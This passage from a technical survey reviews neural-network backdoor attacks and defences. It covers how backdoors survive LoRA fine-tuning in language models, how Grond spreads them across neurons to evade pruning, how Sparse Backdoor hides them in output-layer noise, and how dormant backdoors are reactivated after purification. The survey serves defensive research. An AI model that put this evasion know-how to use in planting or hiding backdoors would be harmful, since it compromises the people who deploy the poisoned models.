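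Unlike Pham and colleagues, they measured curvature along the direction of fine-tuning. This curvature is $\kappa=\Delta^\top H\Delta/\|\Delta\|^2$, where Δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the original loss. The quadratic rule predicts forgetting from it.

SAM lowered κ, and Watts and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to this rather than to the weights moving less. The rule usually overestimated the actual loss, especially when fine-tuning used a high learning rate, so it is more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

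Running SAM only near the end of training was enough to reduce forgetting in a larger model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Forgetting fell by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% after fine-tuning on another and 35% after fine-tuning on general instructions. It did not fall after fine-tuning on music data, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

A model learns a backdoor before fine-tuning, as it does its ordinary skills, so a flatter starting point could plausibly protect the backdoor too. But when few examples are poisoned, the overall loss can be flat while the loss on triggered inputs stays sharp, so SAM may protect a backdoor less than it protects ordinary skills. The pretraining results make the flatness explanation of SBL more credible, but they do not test it.

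### Why low-rank fine-tuning leaves backdoors in place

Some backdoors survive fine-tuning because the method barely disturbs them, however sharp they are. Many users adapt language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and learns an addition to it:

$$W'=W+s\,BA.$$

B and A are thin matrices, so their product has low rank and LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. The factor s scales their product when it is added.

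Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, tested ordinary backdoors with no special protection against fine-tuning. The triggers were a rare word, "mn", or a fixed sentence. Their own variant of LoRA, called RoRA, strengthens the update and steers it away from the main directions of the original weights. The table gives the ASR of the rare-word backdoor after each kind of fine-tuning on SST-2, in percent:

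| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.48 |
| RoBERTa | 13.75 | 99.74 | 6.49 |
| LLaMA | 33.66 | 100.0 | 2.31 |

The backdoors were the same, so their survival under LoRA is not evidence that the attacker had found a flat region. Full fine-tuning does not always remove a backdoor either. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, it left the ASR of both triggers above 98% on all three models.

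The usual explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to overwrite the backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the update is mainly too weak and points in unhelpful directions. They analyse a linear classifier in which the original weights favour the attacker's label on a triggered input. Let $\sigma_W$ and $\sigma_\Delta$ be the largest singular values of W and BA, which measure the most that each matrix can stretch an input. The correct label wins once

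$$s>\frac{\beta}{a}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta},$$

where β is the backdoor's strength on that input relative to $\sigma_W$, and a measures how reliably the update favours the correct label, less the part of that effect that the trigger can undo. For the result to hold, β has to be the backdoor's full strength. The published assumption sets only a minimum for it, and a stronger backdoor could survive beyond the stated threshold.

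In the BERT and RoBERTa models, $\sigma_\Delta$ was far smaller than $\sigma_W$, so the threshold was high. Luong and Chen tested the idea on LLaMA by increasing s after training, which strengthens the update without changing its rank. The ASR stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply, which is good evidence that rank alone was not the obstacle. Very large values of s also reduced clean accuracy.

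## Backdoors spread across many neurons

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning may still be easy to prune if only a few neurons carry it. Suppose a trigger raises the score of the target class by 20, when 10 would be enough to change the prediction. If one channel in a layer of 512 supplies all 20, deleting it removes the backdoor and leaves 511 channels for normal classification. If 200 channels supply 0.1 each, deleting the ten most responsive lowers the total only to 19. To bring it below 10, the defender would have to delete more than 100 channels, which would probably reduce clean accuracy.

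### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues introduced a measure of how strongly each channel responds to a trigger, called trigger-activated change (TAC). It is the average change in the channel's output when someone adds the trigger to an image. For channel k of layer l, with $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ as its output on image x, T(x) as the triggered image and D as a set of clean images,

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(T(x))\big\|_2.$$

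In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, a few channels in some layers had extremely high values.

TAC is an analyst's tool and not a defence, because calculating it requires the trigger. A defender who had the trigger would hardly need TAC, since they could simply train the model to give triggered images their true labels. CLP, the pruning method from the same paper, therefore uses an upper bound on each channel's sensitivity, calculated from the weights:

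$$\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i<l}\sigma(W^{(i)}).$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ is the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer i can stretch its input. The product of the $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ terms is the same for every channel in a layer, so CLP only needs to compare the channels' weights. Channels with high TAC usually had a high bound too.

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, came closer to estimating TAC without the trigger. For each class k, they find the shortest vector $s_k$ that would make the model choose that class for every clean image $x_i$, if it were added to the last hidden representation φ:

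$$\min_{s_k}\ \tfrac12\|s_k\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(\phi(x_i)+s_k)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and } j\neq k.$$

A backdoor tends to pull the boundary of the target class towards the other classes, so the vector for that class should be unusually short. In their tests, the vector was unusually short and closely matched the true TAC values. They then fine-tuned the model to classify images correctly despite this shift. Across six older attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.71% to 2.43%, and accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. They did not test an attack designed to spread the backdoor across many neurons.

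A high TAC shows that a channel responds to the trigger, but the response may have little effect on the prediction. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply TAC by the CLP bound to find channels that both respond to the trigger and influence the prediction. A low TAC can also be misleading, because rescaling the weights can change TAC, just as it can change sharpness.

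### What existing attacks leave in the weights

Xu and colleagues cover 12 existing attacks and 17 defences, but they test all 12 attacks against only nine of the defences. These nine are purification methods, four based on pruning and five on fine-tuning. The other eight defences detect backdoored models or triggered inputs, or filter training data, and Xu and colleagues apply them mainly to their own attack, Grond.

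On CIFAR-10, each of the 12 existing attacks failed against at least one of the nine purification methods. Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed when its ASR falls below 60%. That threshold is generous to the defences, but the finding doesn't depend on it, because the best defence against each attack left an ASR below 2% for 11 attacks and 24% for Narcissus. FT-SAM was the only method that brought all 12 below 60%.

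Backdoors with hard-to-see triggers were often the easiest to prune. The average ASR after pruning was 2.59% for the warping attack WaNet, but 33.90% for BadNets and 39.71% for Blend. Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller change to the image needs a stronger response inside the network. That would fit their TAC measurements, which showed prominent neurons in ten of the attacks.

The finding doesn't extend to every dataset. Xu and colleagues tried three purification methods on ImageNet200, and AdvDoor kept an ASR of at least 61% against each.

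### How Grond spreads the backdoor

Grond is a clean-label, supply-chain attack with two parts. One is its trigger, a universal perturbation calculated on a surrogate model. The calculation uses the same loss as the Narcissus trigger, but over the whole training set instead of only the target class.

The other part spreads the backdoor during training. After each pass through the data, the attacker calculates the CLP bound for every channel, replaces the weights of the outliers with the layer's average, and resumes training. If the backdoor depended on one of those channels, the network has to relearn it, and any channel that becomes too sensitive again is reset again. The backdoor can last only if many channels each contribute a little. Setting the outliers to zero, as CLP does, prevented training from converging.

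Since this step uses CLP's own measure, Grond's resistance to CLP is unsurprising, and the other defences are a more independent test. The table shows the ASR on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, in percent, when the attacker poisons 5% or 0.5% of the training set:

| Defence | 5% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.04 | 92.91 |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.73 | 90.96 |
| ANP | 94.01 | 84.04 |
| CLP | 87.89 | 86.82 |
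| RNP | 85.22 | 84.63 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.28 | 82.96 |
| FT-SAM | 80.07 | 76.92 |
| I-BAU | 93.92 | 79.68 |
| FST | 99.92 | 92.71 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 99.00 | 91.83 |

At 5% poisoning, the average ASR was 91.71% after pruning and 93.44% after fine-tuning, with accuracy losses of 1.02 and 1.57 points. None of the five methods for detecting backdoored models flagged more than five of the 20 Grond models at this poisoning rate.

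### Where Grond is weak

Grond is much less reliable on other networks. Xu and colleagues tried four more architectures, each with two versions of the trigger, against FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST. The ASR fell below 60% in seven of the 24 tests. The table gives the rows with the weakest results, and one for comparison, in percent:

| Victim network | Surrogate for the trigger | No defence | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
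|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 95.31 | 78.42 | 14.53 | 92.68 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 95.62 | 23.88 | 48.14 | 88.94 |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 81.07 | 16.91 | 54.76 | 71.29 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.83 | 2.17 | 91.67 | 3.82 |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.24 | 90.14 | 97.21 | 97.29 |

FT-SAM almost eliminated one of the InceptionNeXt backdoors without loss of accuracy. The two InceptionNeXt models had the same spreading step but different triggers, so spreading alone doesn't protect a backdoor. Xu and colleagues think the ResNet-18 trigger transfers poorly to InceptionNeXt because of the network's large filters. But the trigger worked well before purification, so poor transfer would have to make the network learn the backdoor less firmly.

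A version with false labels was also erratic. FT-SAM reduced its ASR to zero at 5% poisoning, but left it at 99.04% at 0.5%.

Even without a defence, Grond is weaker on some harder datasets. Tajalli and colleagues measured an ASR of 58.7% on CIFAR-100, 76.3% on Tiny-ImageNet and 60.2% on Imagenette, a ten-class ImageNet subset. To get these results, they had to poison about 70% of the target class on CIFAR-100 and about 80% on Tiny-ImageNet.

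As with Narcissus, it is unclear whether Grond's trigger would also work on a clean model. The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation by construction, and Xu and colleagues do not report its ASR on an unpoisoned network. The Imagenette results suggest a real backdoor, because the ASR was only 1.81% when Tajalli and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the data instead of 5%. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 76.6% at 0.3% poisoning, so a clean model's response could account for more of the effect there.

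Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small perturbations, lowered Grond's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 only from 98.04% to 89.69%. The model seems to have learned something about this particular trigger. Yet it classified 62.24% of images correctly under a standard search for damaging perturbations. If both figures are right, the search either missed the trigger or used smaller changes than the trigger does.

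### Spreading, entanglement and flatness

A backdoor can be spread across many neurons without being entangled with normal classification. If 200 neurons carried the backdoor and did nothing else, a defender who found them could delete them all without losing accuracy. Deleting Grond's high-TAC neurons reduced clean accuracy, which suggests that the backdoor shares neurons with normal classification. Few neurons in the Grond model had prominent TAC values, which is the evidence that its backdoor is spread out.

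The class-derived trigger may cause some of this sharing, but the spreading step also works without one. Xu and colleagues added the step to other attacks and tested them against ANP. The ASR after pruning rose for all of them, most clearly for BadNets and Blend, which use arbitrary triggers, and for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. The gains were small for WaNet, Input-Aware and Bpp, which slightly reduces the number of colours. Xu and colleagues suspect that such faint triggers cannot work without prominent neurons. ANP was the only defence in this comparison, so the results don't show that the step would protect these attacks from fine-tuning.

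On ResNet-18, the trigger alone does little to protect the backdoor. AdvDoor uses the same trigger and target class as Grond, and FT-SAM cut its ASR to 1.23%. On InceptionNeXt, removing the spreading step made Grond vulnerable to FT-SAM but not to CLP, after which the ASR was about 97% with or without the step.

Spreading the backdoor also seems to require control over training. Xu and colleagues tried to get the same effect from poisoned data alone, by adding a few triggered images with correct labels to the other classes. The strongest version had an ASR of 90.78%, which CLP reduced to 5.84%.

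Spreading the backdoor may make triggered images overlap with the target class in the network's representation, but this is less certain. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that the overlap is a by-product of a faint trigger and inconspicuous weights. In their two-dimensional plots, triggered images mix better with the target class when the attack includes the spreading step. However, such plots can distort distances, and Xu and colleagues did not vary the trigger and the weights separately.

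Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in the image, the representation and the weights. Tajalli and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Grond, measured this and found support for the claim about the weights but not the one about the image. They found no family of attacks that left little trace in all three.

The link to flatness is mostly conjecture. Grond doesn't minimise sharpness, and Xu and colleagues did not measure the curvature of the triggered loss. They did add random noise to the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel's output. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, while the ASR rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. The backdoor tolerates random changes to those layers, but this test reveals little about the few directions in which a backdoor may be sharp. They also didn't test any other backdoored model for comparison. A simpler explanation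 for Grond's resistance to FT-SAM is that FT-SAM shrinks unusually large weights, which Grond's training has already removed.

### Hiding a backdoor in random noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents Sparse Backdoor, an attack that hides a backdoor in the weights of an already trained classifier. It changes only the fully connected layers that turn the classifier's representation into class scores. In a ResNet-18 or a vision transformer (ViT), that is just the final layer.

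The attacker optimises a trigger that shifts the representation along a direction s, then changes the weights $w_j$ of each class j to

$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is random noise and $\xi_j$ is a random number, and the target class is assigned the largest $\xi_j$. If the trigger adds $\beta s$ to the representation, the score of class $j$ rises by roughly $\beta\xi_j$, so the target class's score rises most. Clean images have only a small component along $s$, so their scores should change less.

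The name is misleading because the direction in the experiments is spread over many neurons and is sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. In the basic theory, by contrast, s itself has only a few non-zero entries.

Choudhary and colleagues prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether noisy data vary more along one unknown sparse direction. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when the extra variation is weak enough. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy model was not trained naturally. Choudhary and colleagues reply that it gives nearly the same predictions as the original model, so a sound detector must treat it as clean. But a detector that flagged both the backdoored and the noisy model would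 raise false alarms only on models with added noise, which honest suppliers rarely release.

The models in the experiments also seem to fall outside the proof's conditions. Let θ be the variance of ξ divided by the variance of each noise entry. As layers grow, the proof requires θ to become small compared with $k\sqrt{\log d/m}$, where d is the size of the representation, k the number of non-zero entries in s and m the number of altered weight vectors. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, this expression is about 17, while θ was at least 9,200. The condition sets no exact limit for a single network, but θ was more than 500 times larger than the expression. When θ is 9,200, the hidden direction has about 18 times the energy of all the noise combined, so a defender with the original weights could subtract them from the altered ones and probably find the direction with ordinary PCA. Detection is harder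 without the original weights, and three existing detectors did little better than chance.

The proof doesn't cover removal. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on clean images equal to 1% of the training set. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and ConvNet is a small convolutional network:

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before → after attack | ASR on the clean model | ASR on the backdoored model | ASR after fine-tuning |
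|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 80.2 → 74.1 | 0.3 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| ConvNet, SVHN | 91.1 → 85.2 | 28.6 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| ConvNet, GTSRB | 88.7 → 80.8 | 11.6 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 1.8 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.3 → 85.2 | 0.9 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 94.4 → 87.4 | 2.8 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 97.5 → 97.3 | 18.6 | 99.6 | over 99 |
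| ViT, SVHN | 96.9 → 95.5 | 0.4 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 98.0 → 97.6 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The backdoor survived best in the ViT and worst in ResNet-18. Part of the reason may be how clean images affect the final layer. With z as an image's representation and $p_j$ as the probability the model gives class j, the gradient for $w_j$ has a component along s of

$$(p_j-\mathbf 1[y=j])\,(z\cdot s).$$

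Fine-tuning can change the backdoor direction only to the extent that clean images overlap with it and the model still makes errors on them. The average cosine overlap was 0.11 to 0.18 for the ViT and 0.27 to 0.31 for ResNet-18. The ViT also had higher accuracy, so its gradients were probably smaller. ConvNet doesn't fit this explanation, because its overlap was lowest on GTSRB, where fine-tuning removed almost all of the backdoor.

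For ResNet-18 and the ViT, a defender could discard the attacker's final layer and train a new one on clean images, as FST does at the start. The attack doesn't change the layers underneath, so this would remove everything the attacker had added, even if the defender hadn't detected it. The trigger would then have roughly the effect it has on a clean model, which was 1.8% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy would depend on how many clean images the defender has. Choudhary and colleagues tested neither this repair nor any pruning method. Eggen and colleagues' own attack, which strengthens a direction that already separates two classes, resisted Fine-Pruning. But it also changes only the output layer, so it should be vulnerable to the same repair.

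## Whether a backdoor is removed or only suppressed

A low attack success rate (ASR) after purification shows that the original trigger no longer works on the model's current weights. At least three different conditions can produce that result:

- The backdoor is gone, and the model behaves like one trained only on clean data.
- The backdoor is dormant, and slight retraining brings it back.
- The backdoor still works, but only with a modified trigger.

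An evaluator can test for dormancy by briefly retraining the purified model on clean images and a few triggered ones, then measuring the ASR again. To test for a modified trigger, the evaluator keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change to the triggered images that makes the model output the target class again. Both tests need a clean model as a control, because any network can learn a backdoor from enough poisoned images, and a strong enough search can find an adversarial perturbation for most networks. If both tests produce the target class no more easily in the purified model than in the clean one, the backdoor is probably gone, although a better search might still find it.

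### Retraining on a handful of images

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues tested whether five purification methods remove a backdoor or leave it dormant. One of the methods was feature shift tuning (FST), which most of the same team had developed. They retrained each purified CIFAR-10 model for five epochs on 1,000 images. One to ten of these images, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the target label.

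They compared the results with a clean model and with "exact purification". This idealised defence fine-tunes the model on images that carry the real trigger and their true labels, so it requires knowledge that a defender lacks. The table gives the ASR before and after retraining, in percent, for a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Model | BadNets | Blend | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
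| Clean | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 8.12 | 0.61 → 1.26 | 0.81 → 1.33 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 → 1.08 | 3.37 → 4.93 | 0.53 → 2.47 | 0.52 → 0.41 |
| ANP | 4.24 → 100 | 0.30 → 54.93 | 0.44 → 82.74 | 0.92 → 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 → 100 | 5.77 → 100 | 1.63 → 93.99 | 2.49 → 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 → 100 | 2.01 → 78.93 | 4.80 → 72.20 | 3.14 → 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 → 100 | 0.81 → 99.87 | 0.63 → 85.53 | 0.41 → 90.36 |
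| BTI-DBF(U) | 1.08 → 100 | 0.00 → 99.8 | 2.46 → 68.57 | 2.64 → 99.97 |

The ASR before retraining gives no warning of what follows. FST had some of the lowest figures and relapsed almost completely.

The test only works with very few poisoned images. Min and colleagues report that ten BadNets images would have significantly raised the clean model's ASR too, hiding the difference. The test is mainly a diagnostic, since an attacker who could retrain the victim's model could plant a new backdoor instead. It would reflect a practical risk if a few poisoned examples got into the data the owner uses for later updates.

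Retraining did not bring back every backdoor. On a ResNet-50, the ASR after I-BAU and retraining was only 17.94% for BadNets and 23.73% for the label-consistent attack. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data with Blend, a ResNet-18 repaired with ANP had an ASR of 0.82% after retraining, lower than the clean model's 2.77%, so by this test ANP had removed the backdoor. At the same poisoning rate, the ASR for BadNets returned to 87.11% after ANP and retraining.

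Backdoors can return just as quickly in language models. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), purified LoRA adapters went from an ASR of 0% to 100% after one epoch on five poisoned examples. An adapter trained on clean data and a base model without an adapter both stayed at 0%.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. But the comparison doesn't include a clean model, so it doesn't show whether OrthoPurify had removed the backdoor, and the model was learning it afresh, or had only suppressed it.

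### Modified triggers

Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors without changing the purified model. They trained a small network to slightly alter each triggered image, so that the purified model would respond to the altered image as the retrained model responds to the original.

Their first version also fooled clean models, which means it had learned ordinary adversarial perturbations. They therefore penalised changes that altered the predictions of an exactly purified model, much as COMBAT penalises triggers that affect a clean classifier. With this penalty, the attack raised the ASR by an average of 66.13 points across the five purification methods and had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger.

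Designing the altered images for this attack requires a retrained copy of the purified model, and therefore its weights. The paper's claim that the attack needs only queries is true only once the attacker has those images. When the researchers designed the changes for one purification method and tested them on models repaired with the others, the average ASR was 32.1%. This is a better guide to what an attacker without the purified weights could achieve.

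*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) optimises a new version of the trigger to reactivate a backdoor after a defence. It covers attackers who have the defended model's weights, who can only query the model, or who must work from a different one. It also proposes a "backdoor existence coefficient" to measure how much of a backdoor remains in a defended model. The attack is less effective if the defender adds noise to every query.

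*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) used a query-based attack of this kind to test three defences on GTSRB: FT-SAM; IMS, the paper's own pruning method; and SAU, which trains a model to resist perturbations that fool both it and the original backdoored model. SAU resisted reactivation somewhat better than IMS, which was comparable to FT-SAM. In half of the tests, the ASR for IMS stayed below 50%.

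However, all three defences classified a similar share of the modified images correctly. SAU's lower ASR therefore meant that it put more of these images in a wrong class other than the target. An evaluator who measures only ASR would count those images as successes for the defence.

### Too close to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain the relapses using mode connectivity, the finding that paths of low loss often connect separately trained networks. The straight line between two good networks may cross a region of high loss, called a barrier, while a curved path avoids it. If the straight line has no barrier, the networks are *linearly* connected.

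With $W_0$ as the weights of the backdoored model and $W_1$ as those of the purified one, the models on the line between them have weights

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1,\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

Clean accuracy hardly changed along this line, but the ASR rose as the backdoored model's share of the mixture increased. With the ordinary purification methods, the ASR tended to exceed 20% once that share passed half. With exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the ordinary methods stop too early, at weights where the trigger no longer works but which are still close to weights where it does.

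As with the straight-line test of Sequential Backdoor Learning (SBL), the length of the line can differ between models. Retraining also may not follow the straight line back. A stronger test is to push the purified model further away and see whether the backdoor still returns.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the defence that Min and colleagues propose, provides that test. The defender first reconstructs a trigger with BTI-DBF and adds it to clean images, keeping their true labels. PAM then trains on these images and ordinary clean ones, using the objective

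$$\min_W\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\!\left(f\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right].$$

At each step, PAM moves a distance ρ from the current weights W back towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to W. The backdoor may still work at that intermediate point after it has stopped working at W. The loss there then remains high, so training keeps moving W away from the backdoored model.

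PAM resembles sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which moves uphill before calculating the gradient. To check whether the direction matters, the researchers combined BTI-DBF with SAM. After retraining, the ASR was at least 92% for all four attacks, compared with at most 8.31% for PAM. The comparison is less informative for Blend, because its ASR under the combination was already 42.49% before retraining.

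The table gives PAM's averages for a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%, in percent. CIFAR-10 has four attacks, and the other datasets have three:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before → after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.57 → 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.83 → 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.10 → 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of around two points, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was almost five. A larger ρ gives more protection but lowers accuracy further. For Blend on CIFAR-10, increasing ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after retraining from 33.29% to 0.30%, while clean accuracy after purification fell from 94.03% to 91.99%. The researchers used different values of ρ for different CIFAR-10 attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. The researchers suggest choosing a value that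 keeps accuracy above a set minimum.

PAM also depends on the reconstructed trigger, which may explain its failure on Narcissus. BTI-DBF(U) barely affected Narcissus in Xu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the trigger it reconstructed was a poor substitute for the real one. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that PAM resisted reactivation well for BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware, but not reliably for Narcissus, SIG or Refool, which uses reflections as triggers. The paper describes the last three attacks as having low "orthogonality" or "linearity", so their backdoors may overlap more with the normal task.

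The same paper proposes BI-BAU, which had an average ASR of 12.48% after reactivation. BTI-DBF, ANP, RNP and SAU all failed the test. These results are the most direct evidence that dormancy is a problem for class-derived triggers as well as simple ones.

### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses curved paths between models. An earlier defence, mode connectivity repair, uses clean images to train a curve between the backdoored model and a lightly fine-tuned copy, then picks a model from the middle of the curve. The two models are so similar that the backdoor often works along the whole curve. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the ASR was still 99.01% after this repair.

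Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC) obtains a more distant endpoint by reordering neurons. Suppose one neuron in a layer responds to wings and another to wheels. If the defender swaps the two neurons along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but its weights are in a different order. Averaging the original and swapped weights would give two neurons that each respond partly to wings and partly to wheels, so there can be a barrier between the two networks even though they compute the same function.

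TSC first reorders a copy of the backdoored model so that its neurons match the original's as poorly as possible. It then trains a curve between the two:

$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_A+2t(1-t)\,\theta_M+t^2\,\theta_B.$$

$\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the fixed ends of the curve, and training adjusts only $\theta_M$, which controls how it bends. Training uses clean images, so it lowers the clean loss along the curve but does nothing to preserve the backdoor. A model near the middle of the curve has a high loss on triggered images, but its clean accuracy is also lower.

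The second stage restores accuracy. TSC reorders the middle model's neurons to match the original again, trains another curve between the two models, and takes a model from that curve. One round is often not enough, so the researchers use three, with brief fine-tuning after each.

They tested TSC on SBL and Narcissus as well as simpler attacks. The table shows clean accuracy and then ASR, in percent, at 1% poisoning. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

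| Attack and dataset | No defence | FT-SAM | Neural Cleanse | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, CIFAR-10 | 93.76 / 94.88 | 93.00 / 49.36 | 93.76 / 94.88 | 90.02 / 36.16 | 91.12 / 12.46 |
| SBL with BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 91.71 / 88.64 | 92.77 / 59.58 | 91.82 / 0.72 | 92.32 / 1.01 | 91.54 / 1.93 |
| SBL with Blend, CIFAR-10 | 92.07 / 91.84 | 93.31 / 82.64 | 92.07 / 91.84 | 92.34 / 16.31 | 90.11 / 6.70 |
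| SBL with Blend, ImageNet100 | 72.68 / 99.17 | 83.92 / 92.69 | 71.42 / 70.14 | 76.78 / 39.29 | 77.16 / 8.87 |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 / 82.87 | 93.05 / 26.80 | 93.68 / 47.87 | 91.36 / 3.24 | 90.65 / 7.88 |

TSC is the only defence that worked well in every row. Neural Cleanse removed the BadNets version of SBL at every poisoning rate, which confirms that SBL doesn't protect BadNets from trigger inversion. With ANP, ASR ranged from 0% at 10% poisoning to 81.48% at 1%.

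The Narcissus figures are uncertain because the undefended ASR may have been lower than listed. Neural Cleanse changes a model only if it flags a backdoor, and clean accuracy stayed exactly the same, which suggests that it left the model unchanged. Yet the listed ASR fell from 82.87% to 47.87%, and the same mismatch appears at the other two poisoning rates. At 5% poisoning, TSC left an ASR of 14.48%, just below Peng and colleagues' 15% threshold for a successful defence, while SAU left 1.57%.

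They also designed an attack that trains the backdoor to work along a whole curve between the model and its reordered copy. TSC still lowered the ASR to at most 7.26% on CIFAR-10 and 9.61% on ImageNet100. They suggest that training on clean images steers the defender's curve away from the region the attacker prepared. The paper's theorem is weaker evidence because it shows only that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss, which can happen without the actual loss rising.

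TSC needs much more computation than ordinary fine-tuning. It trains two curves for 200 epochs each in each of three rounds, or 1,200 epochs in total. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, this takes about three million image passes, compared with five million to train the original model. The defender must also know the original training method.

Accuracy can fall substantially too. On ImageNet100, TSC lowered the accuracy of a clean model from 84.32% to 81.44%, and the accuracy of a model with a Blend backdoor from 84.90% to 75.88%. In a test on CLIP, zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 69.95% to 41.59%, perhaps because the repair images were too different.

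Peng and colleagues did not retrain any of the repaired models on triggered images, and a low ASR alone can't show whether TSC moved the models far enough to prevent a relapse.

### Logit-Margin Repulsion

PAM and TSC try to move the weights away from the backdoor. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (CVPR 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues instead make the target class harder to reach. Their method, LMR, first identifies that class by training the model to misclassify clean images. They expect this to damage normal features more than the backdoor, so the class the damaged model still favours is the likely target. This identified the target class correctly in all of their tests.

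They then return to the original model and train it on clean images from the other classes. With $z_j$ as the model's score for class j and c as the suspected target class, the main penalty is

$$\max\!\left(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m\right).$$

The penalty is zero only when some other class scores at least m higher than the target class. The researchers set m to 3, which makes that class at least 20 times as probable as the target. A trigger that only raises the target's score must then raise it by more than 3 to change the prediction. Finally, LMR deletes the last-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the model to recover accuracy on that class.

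With a defence set of 1%, LMR lowered the average success rate of nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.80% to 0.53%. Clean accuracy fell from 95.55% to 95.03%. Even with ten clean images, the success rate fell to about 0.5% for BadNets and for LIRA, which uses a nearly invisible trigger.

LMR also worked on backdoors that are inactive until someone compresses the model. It cut the ASR from 99.73% to 0.47% for an attack that activates when the user stores the weights with fewer bits. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case where a pretrained image encoder seems harmless at release, but the backdoor appears after the user fine-tunes it on clean data.

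Yang and colleagues did not test Narcissus, SBL or Grond, so their evidence doesn't cover the class-derived, flat or dispersed backdoors that those attacks create. Their method may struggle with these backdoors, because RNP, which also relies on unlearning clean images, left both Narcissus and Grond largely intact in tests by Xu and colleagues. If the trigger shares features with normal classification, unlearning clean images may damage both, and the target class may no longer stand out. An all-to-all attack would cause a different problem because it has no single target class.

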